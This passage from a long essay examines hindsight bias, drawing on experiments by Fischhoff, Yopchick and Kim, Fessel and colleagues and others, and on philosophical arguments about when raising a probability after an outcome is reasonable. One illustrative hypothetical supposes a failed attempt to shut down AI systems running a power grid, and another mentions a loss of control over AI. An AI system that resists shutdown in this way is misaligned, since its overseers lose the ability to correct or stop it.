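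Building a causal model also seems to take effort, although Fischhoff had suggested that people absorb an outcome automatically. In another experiment by the same team, which Bernstein and colleagues describe, participants kept either a two-digit or an eight-digit number in mind. Only those with the two-digit number showed hindsight bias, presumably because remembering the longer number left too little attention for working out causes. But participants rehearsed their number both when they learned the outcome and when they made the later judgment, so it isn't clear which one the longer number disrupted. If finding causes is what takes effort, a historian who spends years on them could end up more biased than a hurried reader, unless the historian spends as long considering how events might have gone differently.

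The theory also suggests that people can show hindsight bias without being sure of the outcome, because they can build a causal model around a guess. Von der Beck gives the example of flight MH370, which vanished from radar in March 2014. People soon knew that something terrible had happened and formed their own ideas of what it was. In two studies, she found that a plausible guess about what had happened produces about as much hindsight bias as definite knowledge does. People who only suspect that a disaster has become unavoidable might therefore start to find its causes obvious before anyone has confirmed the suspicion.

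### Taking the causes out of the story

If hindsight bias depends on finding a cause for the outcome, it should disappear when people can't find one. *Hindsight bias and causal reasoning* (Yopchick and Kim, 2011) describes a test of this by Wasserman, Lempert and Hastie (1991), who added a sentence to the kind of story Fischhoff had used. The bias disappeared when the sentence attributed the outcome to chance, such as a freak downpour in the dry season that changed the character of the fight. When the sentence credited the tight discipline of the British troops, the bias was the same size as among people who read the outcome without an added cause.

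Yopchick and Kim thought that second result was due to the original stories. It might otherwise count against the theory, since an extra cause should make an outcome look more inevitable. But Fischhoff's passage on the Gurkha war is already full of possible causes, so readers could explain any ending without help.

They therefore cut the stories down to three sentences at most. They tested 150 students at Northeastern University in Boston, in six groups of 25. Everyone read four stories, about an epidemic, a trial, a search for gold and a battle between the Hutus and the Tutsis. In the battle story, two groups read a relevant fact, that the Hutus had shown superior discipline in 90% of earlier battles. Two other groups read that the Hutus had begun the day by travelling west in 90% of earlier battles, and the remaining two read no extra fact. One group in each pair also learned that the Hutus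 had won. Everyone then estimated how likely a Hutu victory would seem to someone who had not read the extra information.

The average estimates across all four stories were:

| What the students read besides the event | Not told the outcome | Told the outcome | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.2% | 53.7% | 0.5 |
| An irrelevant fact | 48.4% | 55.2% | 6.8 |
| A relevant fact | 60.3% | 68.8% | 8.5 |

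Only the difference in the bottom row was statistically significant. Yopchick and Kim concluded that knowing an outcome produces hindsight bias only if people also have a fact that could explain it.

The figures are consistent with this conclusion but don't establish it. The theory predicts a clearly larger difference with a relevant fact than with an irrelevant one, but the difference was 8.5 points with the relevant fact and 6.8 with the irrelevant one, and Yopchick and Kim did not report a test comparing the two. The groups were also small. With 25 people in each, an ordinary test would detect an effect of the average size in Guilbault and colleagues' meta-analysis only about one time in four, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest bias among students who read the outcome alone.

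Among students who didn't know the outcome, those who had read the relevant fact gave the Hutus about seven points more than those who had read nothing extra, even though the first group had been told to answer as someone without that fact would. People seem to have trouble setting aside a plausible cause, just as they have trouble setting aside a known outcome.

Yopchick and Kim also cite Miceli and colleagues (2010), who found that the bias was strongest when people read about events in chronological order and weaker when the order was random. People rely heavily on the order of events to decide what caused what, so a jumbled sequence probably makes it harder for them to build a causal model.

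### When no explanation turns up

Surprise can strengthen or weaken hindsight bias, which puzzled researchers until Pezzo (2003) distinguished two kinds of surprise. Initial surprise is the clash between an outcome and people's expectations. Resultant surprise is what remains after they have tried to make sense of the outcome. According to Bernstein and colleagues' explanation of his model, an outcome that causes no initial surprise leaves little room for bias, because people's expectations were already close to it. If an outcome surprises people and they manage to explain it, they show the full bias. If they try to explain it and fail, they say something like "I never would have known that!", and the bias is small or even reverses.

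Calvillo and Gomes (2011) found a matching pattern with animations of traffic, some of which ended in a crash. One group, who didn't know the ending, stopped the animation as soon as they were certain a crash would occur. A second group watched it to the end, then watched it again and judged when someone seeing it for the first time would stop it. The second group showed no bias for unsurprising crashes. They thought first-time viewers would foresee moderately surprising crashes earlier than those viewers really did, and highly surprising crashes later.

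Yopchick and Kim also tested whether knowing an outcome could make it seem less likely. They gave 100 new students the same stories with different endings, in which the disciplined Hutus now lost. Students who knew about both the discipline and the defeat gave the defeat a probability of 39.3%, compared with 56.0% among students who knew about the discipline but not the outcome.

Much of this apparently strong reversal depends on the 56.0%, which is an odd figure. In the first experiment, students who had the same relevant facts and no outcome gave the endings those facts favoured 60.3%, which leaves 39.7% for the opposite endings. Measured against 39.7%, there would be no reversal. Yopchick and Kim had changed the wording of the question between the experiments, and they always listed the supposedly true outcome first. Either might have affected the answers. When students read the outcome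 with no extra fact, their estimate rose from 52.2% to 59.8%. That rise just missed statistical significance, but it is another reason to doubt that people need a ready-made cause before they show any bias.

Groß and Bayen measured all three components in the same people. They had 46 younger and 45 older German adults listen to sixteen everyday stories and rate how foreseeable and how inevitable each outcome was, before and after hearing it. The stories didn't explain why things turned out well or badly. On a scale from 0 to 100, ratings of foreseeability fell by 12.6 points after people heard the outcome, and ratings of inevitability fell by 8.5. Yet when people recalled what they had expected, their memories shifted towards the outcome by 7.2 points.

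Groß and Bayen think the outcomes probably seemed less inevitable because people had trouble explaining them. This is their interpretation, since they did not compare stories with and without explanations, but it agrees with the 2010 experiments. The study does show that people can misremember their expectations in the usual direction while finding an outcome less inevitable than before. A test of memory alone would not have detected the drop in inevitability.

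If Pezzo is right, being astonished by an event protects people from creeping determinism only until someone offers them a convincing explanation. After a disaster, many people look for one.

### Self-protection and disappointment

People who suffer from an outcome, or might be to blame for it, also have reasons to prefer a particular account of the past. Mark and Mellor (1991) found that workers laid off from a manufacturing firm thought the layoffs less foreseeable than workers who kept their jobs and other members of the community did. Psychologists call this defensive processing. If nobody could have seen the layoffs coming, the workers need not blame themselves for failing to prepare. But the laid-off workers may have had less warning than the others, in which case their answers were accurate.

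A stock-market game that Mark and colleagues ran in 2003 makes it less likely that this explanation is complete. Players who suffered a large loss found the result less foreseeable than observers or players who made a large gain did.

Tykocinski (2001) appears to show the opposite. In one experiment, people imagined hurrying to a shop for a limited-time discount on a watch they wanted. Those who imagined arriving too late gave estimates that made their failure seem bound to happen, while those who imagined arriving in time gave estimates closer to chance. After Israel's 1999 election for prime minister, supporters of the defeated candidate, Benjamin Netanyahu, also overestimated how likely the other side's victory had been, more than the winner's supporters did. Tykocinski called this retroactive pessimism. People ease their disappointment by deciding that a better outcome was never possible.

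The conflict largely disappears if the two motives affect different components. The wish to avoid self-blame would make an outcome seem less foreseeable, while the wish to ease disappointment would make it seem more inevitable. The Leipzig supporters showed both changes at once. Whether people had any control over the outcome also seems to matter. Someone whose own decision went wrong has a reason to call the result unforeseeable, but a voter whose candidate lost has little to feel guilty about.

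However, researchers don't fully agree on how to classify the election result. Bernstein and colleagues treat it as a change in inevitability. Roese and Vohs discuss the possibility that people who merely watch a defeat protect their self-esteem by claiming they knew it would happen, which would be a change in foreseeability. Either change could lead a person to raise their estimate of how likely the result had been, so the estimate can't distinguish between them. Roese and Vohs add that people with a strong need for order and control tend to show more hindsight bias, and they also link this need mainly to foreseeability.

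Defensive processing has better evidence than retroactive pessimism, but neither is well established. Groß and Bayen found that perceived foreseeability fell further after bad outcomes than after good ones, as defensive processing predicts. But perceived inevitability also fell further after bad outcomes, whereas retroactive pessimism predicts a rise. They suggest that surprise could explain both results more simply, because most participants expected the stories to end well and were more surprised by the bad endings. The stories may also have been too mild to upset anyone, and the size of participants' bias was unrelated to how sad or angry they thought they would feel. Other attempts to link hindsight bias to people's feelings have also relied mostly on imaginary situations, and Groß and Bayen describe the results as mixed and inconclusive.

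One of the imaginary situations, from Tykocinski and Steinberg (2005), was missing a flight by either 10 or 50 minutes, at a cost of either $30 or $435. Participants listed things they might have done differently, such as checking in a suitcase the day before, and judged how likely these were to have changed the outcome. When the loss was large, people who imagined missing the flight by 10 minutes gave their own ideas less chance of working than people who imagined missing it by 50, although 10 minutes is much easier to make up. Dating a point of no return also requires judging whether different actions would have changed the outcome, so if disappointment makes people underrate the steps that came closest to succeeding, they will put the date too early.

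## When it is reasonable to raise a probability after the event

People who raise their estimate of an outcome's likelihood after it happens may be learning from it. In his 1975 paper, Fischhoff illustrated this with a judge who knew of four struggles just like the one between the British and the Gurkhas, two of which the Gurkhas had won. On hearing that the Gurkhas had won a fifth, the judge could reasonably put their chances above 50%. The judge might also learn from the result how much the climate had hurt the British, or something about colonial wars in general.

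Fischhoff doubted that such learning explained his results, but at that point he relied mainly on remarks by historians who had noticed the effect. Several philosophers, lawyers and psychologists have since argued that much of what is called hindsight bias is reasonable.

### How far one event should move an estimate

Suppose that an event has a fixed chance *p* of happening in situations of a certain kind, and nobody knows what *p* is. Someone's beliefs about *p* have a mean *m*, which is the probability they would give the event beforehand, and a variance *v*, which is larger the less sure they are. If the event happens, each possible value of *p* gains weight in proportion to how likely it made the event. The expected value of *p* then becomes

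E(*p*²) / E(*p*) = (*m*² + *v*) / *m* = *m* + *v*/*m*.

With *m* = 0.5 and *v* = 0.05, the estimate rises to 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. This matches the count available to Fischhoff's judge, who could count two Gurkha victories in four before the news and three in five after it. If the event doesn't happen, the estimate falls to *m* − *v*/(1 − *m*), which is 0.4 here. So anyone who revises upwards after a disaster should also revise downwards when a disaster they thought possible doesn't happen.

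The size of a reasonable rise depends on how unsure people were about the chance beforehand. Someone who knows that a coin is fair has a *v* of zero and learns nothing about the coin from seeing it land heads once. In Fischhoff's first experiment, the average rise was 10.8 points from an average starting point of 25%. Under the formula, that rise would be reasonable if the students' uncertainty about the chance had a standard deviation (the square root of *v*) of about 16 points, which is plausible for an obscure war. The 23-point rise for the British victory would require a standard deviation of about 28 points, which is close to having no idea what the chance was. Learning could therefore explain much of the rise in the first experiment, in which nobody had asked the students to ignore the ending.

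The philosopher Brian Hedden gives a more extreme case in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019). An analyst studying data on a chemical and a rare cancer can't remember how to write one step of the calculation. One version puts the probability of cancer after exposure at 99.9% and the other at 0.1%, so the analyst settles on 50%. If an exposed person then develops the cancer, the first version is almost certainly right, and by the formula the estimate should rise to 99.8%. The outcome gives the analyst good reason to read the same data differently.

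Hedden also points out that outsiders rarely have all the evidence people had at the time. A juror in a case about a derailment can't know everything a long-serving railway employee saw on the track. If evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, learning that a train derailed should make the juror more confident that the employee had seen signs of danger.

One objection is that a perfect reasoner would already know what the evidence supported, and so would learn nothing about that from the outcome. Hedden doubts that even a perfect reasoner could always be certain what the evidence supported. Real people also misjudge evidence, and an outcome can help them find out in which direction. He calls his defence partial because people can still revise too much, or revise to protect their self-esteem.

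Courts have traditionally worried about how outcomes affect jurors, but Wittlin (2016), in *Hindsight Evidence*, argued that a bad outcome can be useful evidence of a bad decision. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, argued that people can use an outcome to judge what others knew if those others may have been in a position to know the chance of such an event and may now be unable or unwilling to say everything they knew. He thought this did not justify using an outcome to judge one's own earlier views.

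### Dorst's argument about one's own earlier opinion

The philosopher Kevin Dorst disagrees with that last point. In *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* (2024), he argues that people should treat their earlier opinions much as they would treat someone else's. For example, a reader who doesn't know whether Dorst likes broccoli might guess that his brother would put the probability at 60%. On learning that Dorst does like it, the reader should raise that guess, because the brother quite possibly knew.

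Dorst needs two assumptions to apply this to people's own past opinions. People must be unsure exactly how confident they were, as they usually are about anything less clear-cut than a coin toss. They must also trust their own judgment, meaning that they expect to have been more confident in things that turned out true than in things that didn't. Their earlier confidence and the truth then have a positive covariance, *c*. If *q* is the probability of the event beforehand, learning that it happened should raise people's estimate of their earlier confidence by *c*/*q*, which is positive exactly when *c* is.

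If people also believe that their opinions are well calibrated, so that things they consider 70% likely happen 70% of the time, *c*/*q* again becomes *v*/*m*, where *m* and *v* describe their uncertainty about their own opinion. Dorst illustrates hindsight bias with someone who says 60% beforehand and later remembers 70%. For a well-calibrated person to shift that much, their uncertainty about their own opinion must have a standard deviation of about 24 points, which is roughly like being unable to tell whether they had thought 36% or 84%. With a standard deviation of only 5 points, they should shift by less than half a point. Dorst defends the direction of the shift but leaves open whether people shift too far. He accepts that the argument fails for people who know exactly what they thought, and cites evidence that hindsight bias shrinks or disappears when the objective probabilities are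 clear.

He considers it foolish to doubt the second assumption without special reason, but it can fail in practice. In the published results of Fischhoff's first experiment, students who had read no ending gave the true endings an average probability of 26.6%, compared with 25% for blind guessing among four endings. They thought the true ending the most likely for the Gurkha war and for Mrs Dewar, but not for George, and they thought it the least likely for the Atlanta event. Anyone who inferred from a true ending that uninformed readers had favoured it would have been right about two events and wrong about two. Four events are too few to generalise from, and people may well do better on subjects they know.

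### An opinion and the number someone wrote down

When Dorst's essay appeared on the forum LessWrong, several readers objected that people who honestly state a probability have no other, truer opinion behind it. One compared hindsight bias to an exam, where seeing the answers afterwards doesn't entitle candidates to say that they really knew them. Dorst replied that people can misstate their own opinions, and that the shift leads to an overestimate only if they stated their opinion accurately the first time.

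This reply doesn't justify people's answers in a memory design, because researchers ask them to recall the number they gave earlier. Someone who has forgotten that number can still reasonably use the outcome as a clue to it. *A Rational Account of Anchor Effects in Hindsight Bias* models recall this way, and its simulations closely match earlier findings that a value distorts recall only when people find it plausible. But if people used the clue correctly, their errors should cancel out on average.

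A simulation in *Code for blog post on hindsight bias* (adambear91, 2025) illustrates the difference. It generates 100,000 true or false statements, a well-calibrated estimate for each, and a blurred memory of each estimate. An ideal reasoner then reconstructs the estimates from the memories and the correct answers. On average, the reconstructed estimates are as far from the truth as the originals.

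The simulated estimates for true statements average about 67%. Someone who had forgotten their estimate would guess 50% without the answer and 67% with it. So learning the answer raises the guess, as Dorst says it should, but only up to the average of what people wrote. An ideal reasoner who knew how good their own forecasts usually were wouldn't overshoot that average, whereas most of Fischhoff and Beyth's students did when they recalled their forecasts of events they believed had happened. The students may have trusted their judgment too much, as Dorst allows, or something other than reasonable inference may have distorted their memories.

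### Better estimates alongside worse recall

Some psychologists defend hindsight bias as a side effect of learning. Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) argue in *A By-product of Knowledge Updating* that people revise what they know when they hear the right answer. If they can't remember their first estimate, they work it out again from the revised knowledge, so it comes out closer to the truth. Helping people recall what they had known reduced the bias, as this account predicts.

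In *Knowledge updating in real-world estimation*, Groß, Kreis and colleagues (2023) tested the idea with the populations of countries. People who learned the true figures remembered their own estimates as more accurate than they had been, but they also made better estimates for countries they had not yet considered. In *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*, Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025) repeated the second 2023 experiment with the sugar content of foods, which is more familiar to most people.

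Kreis describes this experiment in her dissertation, *On the Factors Shaping Numerical Real-World Estimation* (2025). The analysis covered 300 German speakers, who estimated the grams of sugar in 32 foods, such as an 85-gram kiwi. They then saw one of four kinds of information, tried to recall their estimates, and estimated the sugar in 32 new foods.

| What people saw before recalling their estimates | Did recall shift towards the true values? | Were estimates for new foods more accurate? |
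|---|---|---|
| The sugar content of the same foods | Yes | Yes |
| The sugar content of 32 other foods | Yes | Yes |
| The true values for the same foods, labelled as longitudes of European cities | No | No |
| An unrelated text | No | No |

People who saw how much sugar was in other foods, but not in the kiwi, still misremembered their guesses as more accurate than they were. Seeing the right numbers had no such effect when people thought they were longitudes. These results are good evidence that learning about a subject can distort people's memory of what they used to think about it.

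However, recall shifted less than the new estimates improved. If people had simply estimated everything afresh, the two changes should have been about equal, so Kreis concludes that something else also affects recall. For example, people may think about how accurate they were the first time.

These experiments show that hindsight bias doesn't always prevent learning. The distorted memories were still wrong, because the researchers had asked people what they originally answered. Kreis adds that the bias may still do harm when people need to notice how uncertain they were, or how far their first judgment was from the truth.

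The sugar content of foods is also easier to learn about than history, because figures for 32 foods are a good guide to the next 32, while a war or a loss of control over AI provides one outcome and has few close comparisons. As with almanac questions, the results bear only indirectly on creeping determinism.

### Claims that go beyond the evidence

None of these arguments supports confident claims about what uninformed people would have said. In Fischhoff's third experiment, students guessed the answers of other students who had read the same passage without an ending. Those other students had no private knowledge that the ending could have revealed, so Sanchirico's conditions did not hold. Hedden's argument might still justify a small shift, because a true ending is some evidence of what the passage supported. But Fischhoff had assigned the endings at random, and most were false. The students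 guessing couldn't know this, so some of their shift may have been reasonable. It was still an error, because the other students' answers could not depend on an ending they had never seen.

A written estimate also takes precedence over any reconstruction. Someone who wrote 20% before an event and afterwards remembers it as 60% can check the note instead of inferring their earlier estimate from the outcome. They may fairly say that 20% now looks too low, as long as they don't claim to have thought so all along.

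A single case normally can't justify certainty either. Fischhoff's judge, after counting two Gurkha victories in four struggles, would need to see 36 more in a row to put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 95%. By the formula, one occurrence can raise an estimate to 100% only if the person was already sure that the chance was either zero or 100%. That person had already assumed that the outcome was fixed in advance and did not learn this from the event.

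### A test for claims of inevitability

*BAIT* (2026), a benchmark for finding passages in news that could bias readers, classifies a text as showing hindsight bias if it presents an outcome as having been obvious and leaves out how uncertain things were. A text doesn't meet this definition if it reports a real division among analysts and then says that the critics turned out to be right. The rule is useful for spotting careless wording, but a writer can acknowledge the earlier uncertainty and still have no good reason for calling the outcome likely.

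Whether it is reasonable to raise the probability depends on what the outcome revealed about the earlier situation, and on whether those facts would have explained a different outcome equally well. If they would have, they give no reason to think that the actual outcome had been more likely.

Suppose a country tries to shut down the AI systems running its power grid and fails, and a historian writes that failure had been inevitable since the government signed the contract ten years earlier. The historian cites commercial pressure and slow regulators. This explanation gives the claim little support, because if the shutdown had worked, another historian could have cited the same pressure and slow regulators as the reasons worried engineers kept a backup. But suppose engineers investigating the failure discover that the backup controls had never worked. This is a new fact about the earlier situation,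 and it would have made a successful shutdown much harder to explain. The historian could then reasonably give failure a higher probability from the day the country came to depend on those controls, but could not reasonably claim that anyone at the time could have known.

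## How knowing the outcome shifts the date at which it seems settled

A historian who writes that a failure was very likely from a certain day onwards is making a claim about a date as well as a probability. Fischhoff's experiments provide little evidence about dates, because each student judged a situation as it stood at a single moment. To find out whether knowing an outcome changes when it seems to have been settled, researchers need estimates of its probability at a series of moments.

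### Inevitability curves

An inevitability curve plots how likely people judge an outcome to have been at each moment before it happened. Roese and Vohs's 2012 review, *Hindsight bias*, takes the term from work by Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow. The curve usually rises over time, with irregularities where something surprising happened, and reaches 100% when the outcome occurs. Hindsight bias is then the difference between the curve from estimates people make as events unfold and the curve from estimates they make after learning the ending. Plotting estimates by time removes an ambiguity in ordinary talk about the past, since someone who says that a football result looked likely beforehand could mean before kick-off or five minutes from the end.

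The perceived date of settlement is when the curve first reaches a chosen threshold, such as 95%. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but 100% would be a poor choice because very few of Fischhoff's students gave any outcome 100%, even when they knew it had happened. Their curves would have reached 100% only at the event itself.

The date at which an outcome seems settled can come before the point of no return, because a probability includes a guess about what people will do. Suppose a town council has refused for ten years to repair a dam. An engineer may reasonably put the chance of a collapse at 95%, even though one summer's work would still prevent it. The outcome already looks settled, but the point of no return is still to come. A writer who confuses the two will date the point of no return too early, even without any hindsight bias.

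### The right curve at the wrong time

*Hindsight bias redefined* (Fessel, Epstude and Roese, 2009) compared foresight and hindsight curves in four experiments. People followed a short video or written story and estimated, at successive points, how likely a particular outcome was. After learning the ending, they tried to recreate those estimates.

The researchers checked three kinds of accuracy:

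- Linear accuracy is how well the hindsight estimates follow the trend of the original ones over time.
- Rate accuracy is how well they match the slope, meaning how fast the original estimates rose.
- Temporal accuracy is how well they place the whole rise in time.

In an invented example, a viewer estimates the chance of a crash every ten seconds, then tries to recreate those estimates after seeing the crash. The two sets of estimates can differ.

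| | 10 s | 20 s | 30 s | 40 s | 50 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 10% | 20% | 40% | 65% | 85% |
| Same rise, placed ten seconds too early | 20% | 40% | 65% | 85% | 95% |
| "I knew it all along" | 80% | 85% | 88% | 92% | 95% |

The participants' errors resembled the pattern in the middle row. Their hindsight estimates correlated highly with their original ones and rose at about the same rate, but the curve had shifted earlier. They remembered how their confidence had grown but dated each gain too early.

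Fessel and his co-authors therefore called the popular name for hindsight bias, the "knew it all along" effect, a misnomer. Their participants knew they had been uncertain at first but were wrong about how long the uncertainty had lasted. A witness to a disaster could make the same mistake while sincerely describing early doubts, and admitting those doubts might make the witness's dates seem more trustworthy than they are.

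These results also suggest that a raised probability may come from an error in timing. If the probability was rising over time, shifting the whole curve earlier makes the estimate for any given moment higher. Someone who says 65% instead of 40% for the thirtieth second may have inflated the probability, or may have remembered a real 65% from the fortieth second and placed it ten seconds too early. One estimate isn't enough to tell which happened.

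A sudden change in confidence could show whether people remember the whole curve as earlier or inflate every estimate. Suppose a driver brakes at the thirtieth second and a crash suddenly looks less likely. If people move the curve earlier, they should remember their confidence in a crash falling before the driver braked. If they inflate every estimate, the fall should stay at the thirtieth second but start and end at higher values. The curves that *Hindsight bias* reprints from the experiments are smooth fits to the data, so they hide this difference. The difference matters for history because many turning points have a firm date. Few people would remember being alarmed by a treaty before it was signed, but they could easily misdate a worry that grew over several years without a dated event to mark it.

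The event behind those reprinted curves lasted less than a minute. An error of seconds is good evidence of the direction of the bias, but it can't be converted directly into months or years. Unlike a historian of events before living memory, the participants also had their own earlier estimates to remember.

*Hindsight bias* cites several studies in which the bias grew with time, including studies of reactions to the verdicts in O. J. Simpson's criminal trial and President Clinton's impeachment. Roese and Vohs explain that as concrete details fade from memory, people rely more on a general summary, which leaves more room for an overly simple story. They suggest that judgments may be most accurate within perhaps a few hours of an event. If the error in timing grows in the same way, people asked decades after a disaster when it became settled would give an earlier date than people asked the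 same week.

### Remembering a lesson as older than it is

People can misremember how quickly something changed as well as when it changed, at least when they recall what they chose rather than how confident they were. In *I would not have done that*, Sawa, Cremer and colleagues had 100 people play 60 rounds of a game, picking one of three boxes each round in the hope of finding gems. The players weren't told that one position (left, middle or right, depending on the player) never held gems, but they gradually learned to avoid it.

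Immediately afterwards, the players saw the same 60 sets of boxes and earned points for repeating their original choices. They got 66% right, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. But they now tended to avoid the bad position from the first round, when they could not originally have known anything about it. Their recalled choices showed significantly less gradual learning than their real ones. If asked when they had learned to avoid the position, players who trusted these memories would have given far too early a date.

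The effect was modest, however. Players picked the bad position in 25% of the original rounds and in 24% when repeating their choices. The effect also did not appear in a further experiment, in which the researchers told another 100 players the rule and showed them where the gems had been. These players' recalled learning was about as gradual as their real learning. Sawa and colleagues think the distortion is mostly unconscious, and that players who could see the right answer could allow for its influence.

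In their first experiment, players searched grids for black squares, and some of them later learned a hidden rule, that all the grids were symmetrical. These players recalled no fewer wrong guesses on the first grid than the others did, though the researchers had expected them to remember searching it as if they had already known the rule. Both groups recalled about 9 wrong guesses on average when they had made about 14, even though only a little over two minutes had passed. People forget their mistakes quickly, but the evidence that they also remember knowing a lesson before they had learned it comes mainly from one of the three experiments.

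The contrast with Fessel and colleagues may come from what people had to remember. An estimate of 40% shows how unsure someone was, which a choice of the left-hand box does not. If so, an official who remembers only which side they took may be more likely to think they had held their present view from the start than one who remembers how sure they felt.

### When peace became certain and war impossible

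In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock, a political psychologist, and Lebow, a political scientist, used inevitability curves to study how foreign policy specialists think about the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove them on 28 October. The specialists judged how likely a peaceful ending had become as the days passed, and how likely a more violent ending still was over the same days.

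These are two ways of asking about the same thing. The crisis had to end either peacefully or violently, so on any day the two probabilities should add up to 100%, and peace should become certain at the moment war becomes impossible. But the questions draw attention to different facts. Experts may think of Kennedy's caution and Khrushchev's wish for a way out when they ask why peace was coming, but of a nervous submarine captain when they ask how war could still have started.

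Some of the experts divided the violent endings into narrower kinds, such as fighting that stayed in the Caribbean and fighting that spread beyond it, or conventional and nuclear war, and estimated the probability of each separately. Their estimates added up to a higher probability of war than experts gave when they judged war as a single category, and they saw war as possible until later in the crisis. The increase was greater among experts who felt less need for a neat, settled explanation.

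The experts who listed scenarios also contradicted themselves, because their probabilities for peace and for all the kinds of war added up to more than 100%. In an invented example, someone gives peace 90% on a certain day and gives four kinds of war 10%, 8%, 7% and 5%. The kinds of war total 30%, but a 90% chance of peace leaves only 10% for war. This person would reach 95% for peace while still giving war well over 5%, so they would date the point when peace became nearly certain earlier than the point when war became nearly impossible. Two historians could agree about every document from October 1962 and still give different dates because one asked about peace and the other about war.

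Neither date is necessarily right. Tetlock and Lebow's experts were looking back after almost four decades, and there are no day-by-day estimates from 1962 to compare with theirs, so their answers can't show how far knowing the outcome moved the date. Considering scenarios in detail may restore possibilities that hindsight has hidden, but it can also make remote ones seem too likely, since a vivid story of how a war might start is easy to believe. If the estimates add up to more than 100%, at least one of them is too high, but the total doesn't show which.

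### Recognising a face too soon

Vision allows a more direct test because researchers can measure how much someone could see when they recognised an image. Harley, Carlsen and Loftus (2004) showed people heavily blurred photographs of celebrities that slowly became clear, and recorded when they recognised each face. Afterwards, people either tried to recall how blurred the face had been when they recognised it or predicted how blurred it would be when someone else first did. Across three experiments, they overestimated how well people who did not already know whose face it was would do. The bias was stronger for faces they had already seen in the recognition task.

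Because the pictures only became clearer over time, choosing a blurrier picture means choosing an earlier moment. Harley and her colleagues proposed that someone who knows whose face it is finds the blurred picture easier to read, and mistakes this ease for a property of the picture. The bias seems to depend on learning the answer along the way. People who start with a clear face and watch it blur know from the beginning who it is, and they don't make the same mistake when judging the point at which they could no longer recognise it.

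Doctors face a similar problem in court. *Hindsight bias* opens with a patient who sues her physician for missing a tumour on an X-ray that looks normal to the unaided eye. A second physician, who has a later X-ray on which the tumour is unmistakable, testifies that the first should have seen it. The second physician may see a real shadow on the earlier X-ray, but that doesn't establish that someone who didn't know where to look could have seen it. We would need to establish that to date the moment when the first physician could have found the tumour.

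### When people looking on are surer than people looking back

The bias sometimes reverses. *The Propensity Effect* (Roese, Fessel and colleagues, 2006) describes this reversal in a study of whether computer animations of traffic accidents worsen jurors' hindsight bias. Participants either watched an animation or read a description with diagrams. Within each group, some learned only about normal traffic, some also learned of a driver's error, and some learned of both the error and the serious accident that followed.

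Animation more than doubled the ordinary hindsight bias. But people who watched the error and not the accident were more likely to say they could see a serious accident coming than people who had watched the accident happen. This occurred only with animations, and only when people made their judgment shortly before the accident. Roese and Vohs (2010), in *The Visualization Trap*, compare this effect to the brief certainty that a well-hit baseball is going out of the park. They argue that people mistake the ease of following a movement for knowledge of where it will end. The effect disappeared when people could page through still pictures of the same scenes at their own speed.

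In hindsight, the propensity effect could make an outcome seem to have been settled later, at least by a strict standard. For example, people looking back might give an accident higher odds than onlookers do until the last two seconds, and lower odds after that. They would then date the moment it became more likely than not too early, and the moment it became 95% likely too late.

Calvillo and Gomes (2010), in *The hindsight bias in temporal predictions of animated automobile accidents*, used the same method as in their 2011 study, in which viewers stop an animation once a crash seems certain. People who had already watched the crash thought that a first-time viewer would become certain later than real first-time viewers did. Calvillo and Gomes called this hindsight bias, but the shift is in the opposite direction from the one Fessel and colleagues found, and looks more like the propensity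 effect. In the 2011 experiment, the direction depended on how surprising the crash was.

Part of the delay might come from the instructions. The people who stopped the animations without knowing the ending had learned that some of them contained accidents, so they were watching for one. Those who imagined a first-time viewer may have pictured someone who wasn't watching for an accident, and who really would take longer to become certain.

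So far, the reversal has appeared with moving objects whose path people can follow. Most historical developments are too slow to watch in this way. People learn about them from words and still images, and Roese and his colleagues found no reversal with those. For slow events, the shift to an earlier time that Fessel and colleagues found is therefore the better guide, although their experiments were also very short.

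### From a change in odds to a change of date

The following calculation illustrates how far a date might move if the process took years, but it is not an estimate from data. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because multiplying the odds by a fixed number always adds the same amount to the log-odds.

Suppose that in foresight the log-odds of an outcome rise by *k* every year, and that knowing the outcome multiplies the odds by *m* at every moment. The hindsight curve is then ln *m* higher than the foresight curve, so it reaches any threshold (ln *m*)/*k* years too early. With the average multiplier from Fischhoff's first experiment, 1.96, ln *m* is about 0.67, so the date moves 0.67/*k* years earlier.

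The table starts each process at a foresight probability of 50% and uses a threshold of 95%.

| *k* | Odds multiply each year by | Years to reach 95% in foresight | Years to reach 95% in hindsight | Date moves earlier by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 11.8 | 9.1 | 32 months |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 5.9 | 4.5 | 16 months |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 8 months |
| 2 | 7.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 4 months |

The bias in probability is the same in every row. On the date when the outcome seems in hindsight to have reached 95%, people at the time would have given it about 91%. Few readers would object to a historian who wrote 95% instead. But if the odds were changing slowly, they took a long time to rise from 91% to 95%, and all of that time is lost from the period in which the outcome still seemed open. Slow processes would therefore be misdated by the most months, although the error is always about 23% of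 the time from even odds to the threshold.

The constant multiplier is an assumption. In Fischhoff's experiment the multiplier ranged from 1.2 to 3.5, which for *k* = 0.5 would move the date by about 4 to 30 months. He also found larger multipliers for less likely outcomes. If that pattern holds along a curve, hindsight raises the early part more than the late part, and the date at which an outcome became more likely than not would move further than the date at which it became 95% likely. Some of the rise in his students' estimates may have been reasonable learning from the outcome, in which case not all of the shift would be a mistake.

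The finding of Fessel and colleagues fits a constant multiplier well, because when log-odds rise in a straight line, multiplying the odds by a fixed number has the same effect as moving the curve earlier without changing its slope. But the finding doesn't show how large the error would be in a slower process. People might misplace their confidence by a fixed share of an event's length, as in the table, or by a fixed amount of time. A fixed error of a few seconds would hardly matter for a process that takes ten years. Researchers could test which is true by showing the same story at different speeds and measuring whether the error grows as the story slows down.

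Disagreement about the threshold can matter even more than the bias. With *k* = 0.5, a historian who calls an outcome settled at 90% will date it about 18 months earlier than one who waits for 95%, and nearly five years earlier than one who waits for 99%. All three could have the same foresight curve in mind. So anyone who attributes a difference between two dates to hindsight first needs to know what each writer meant by "settled".

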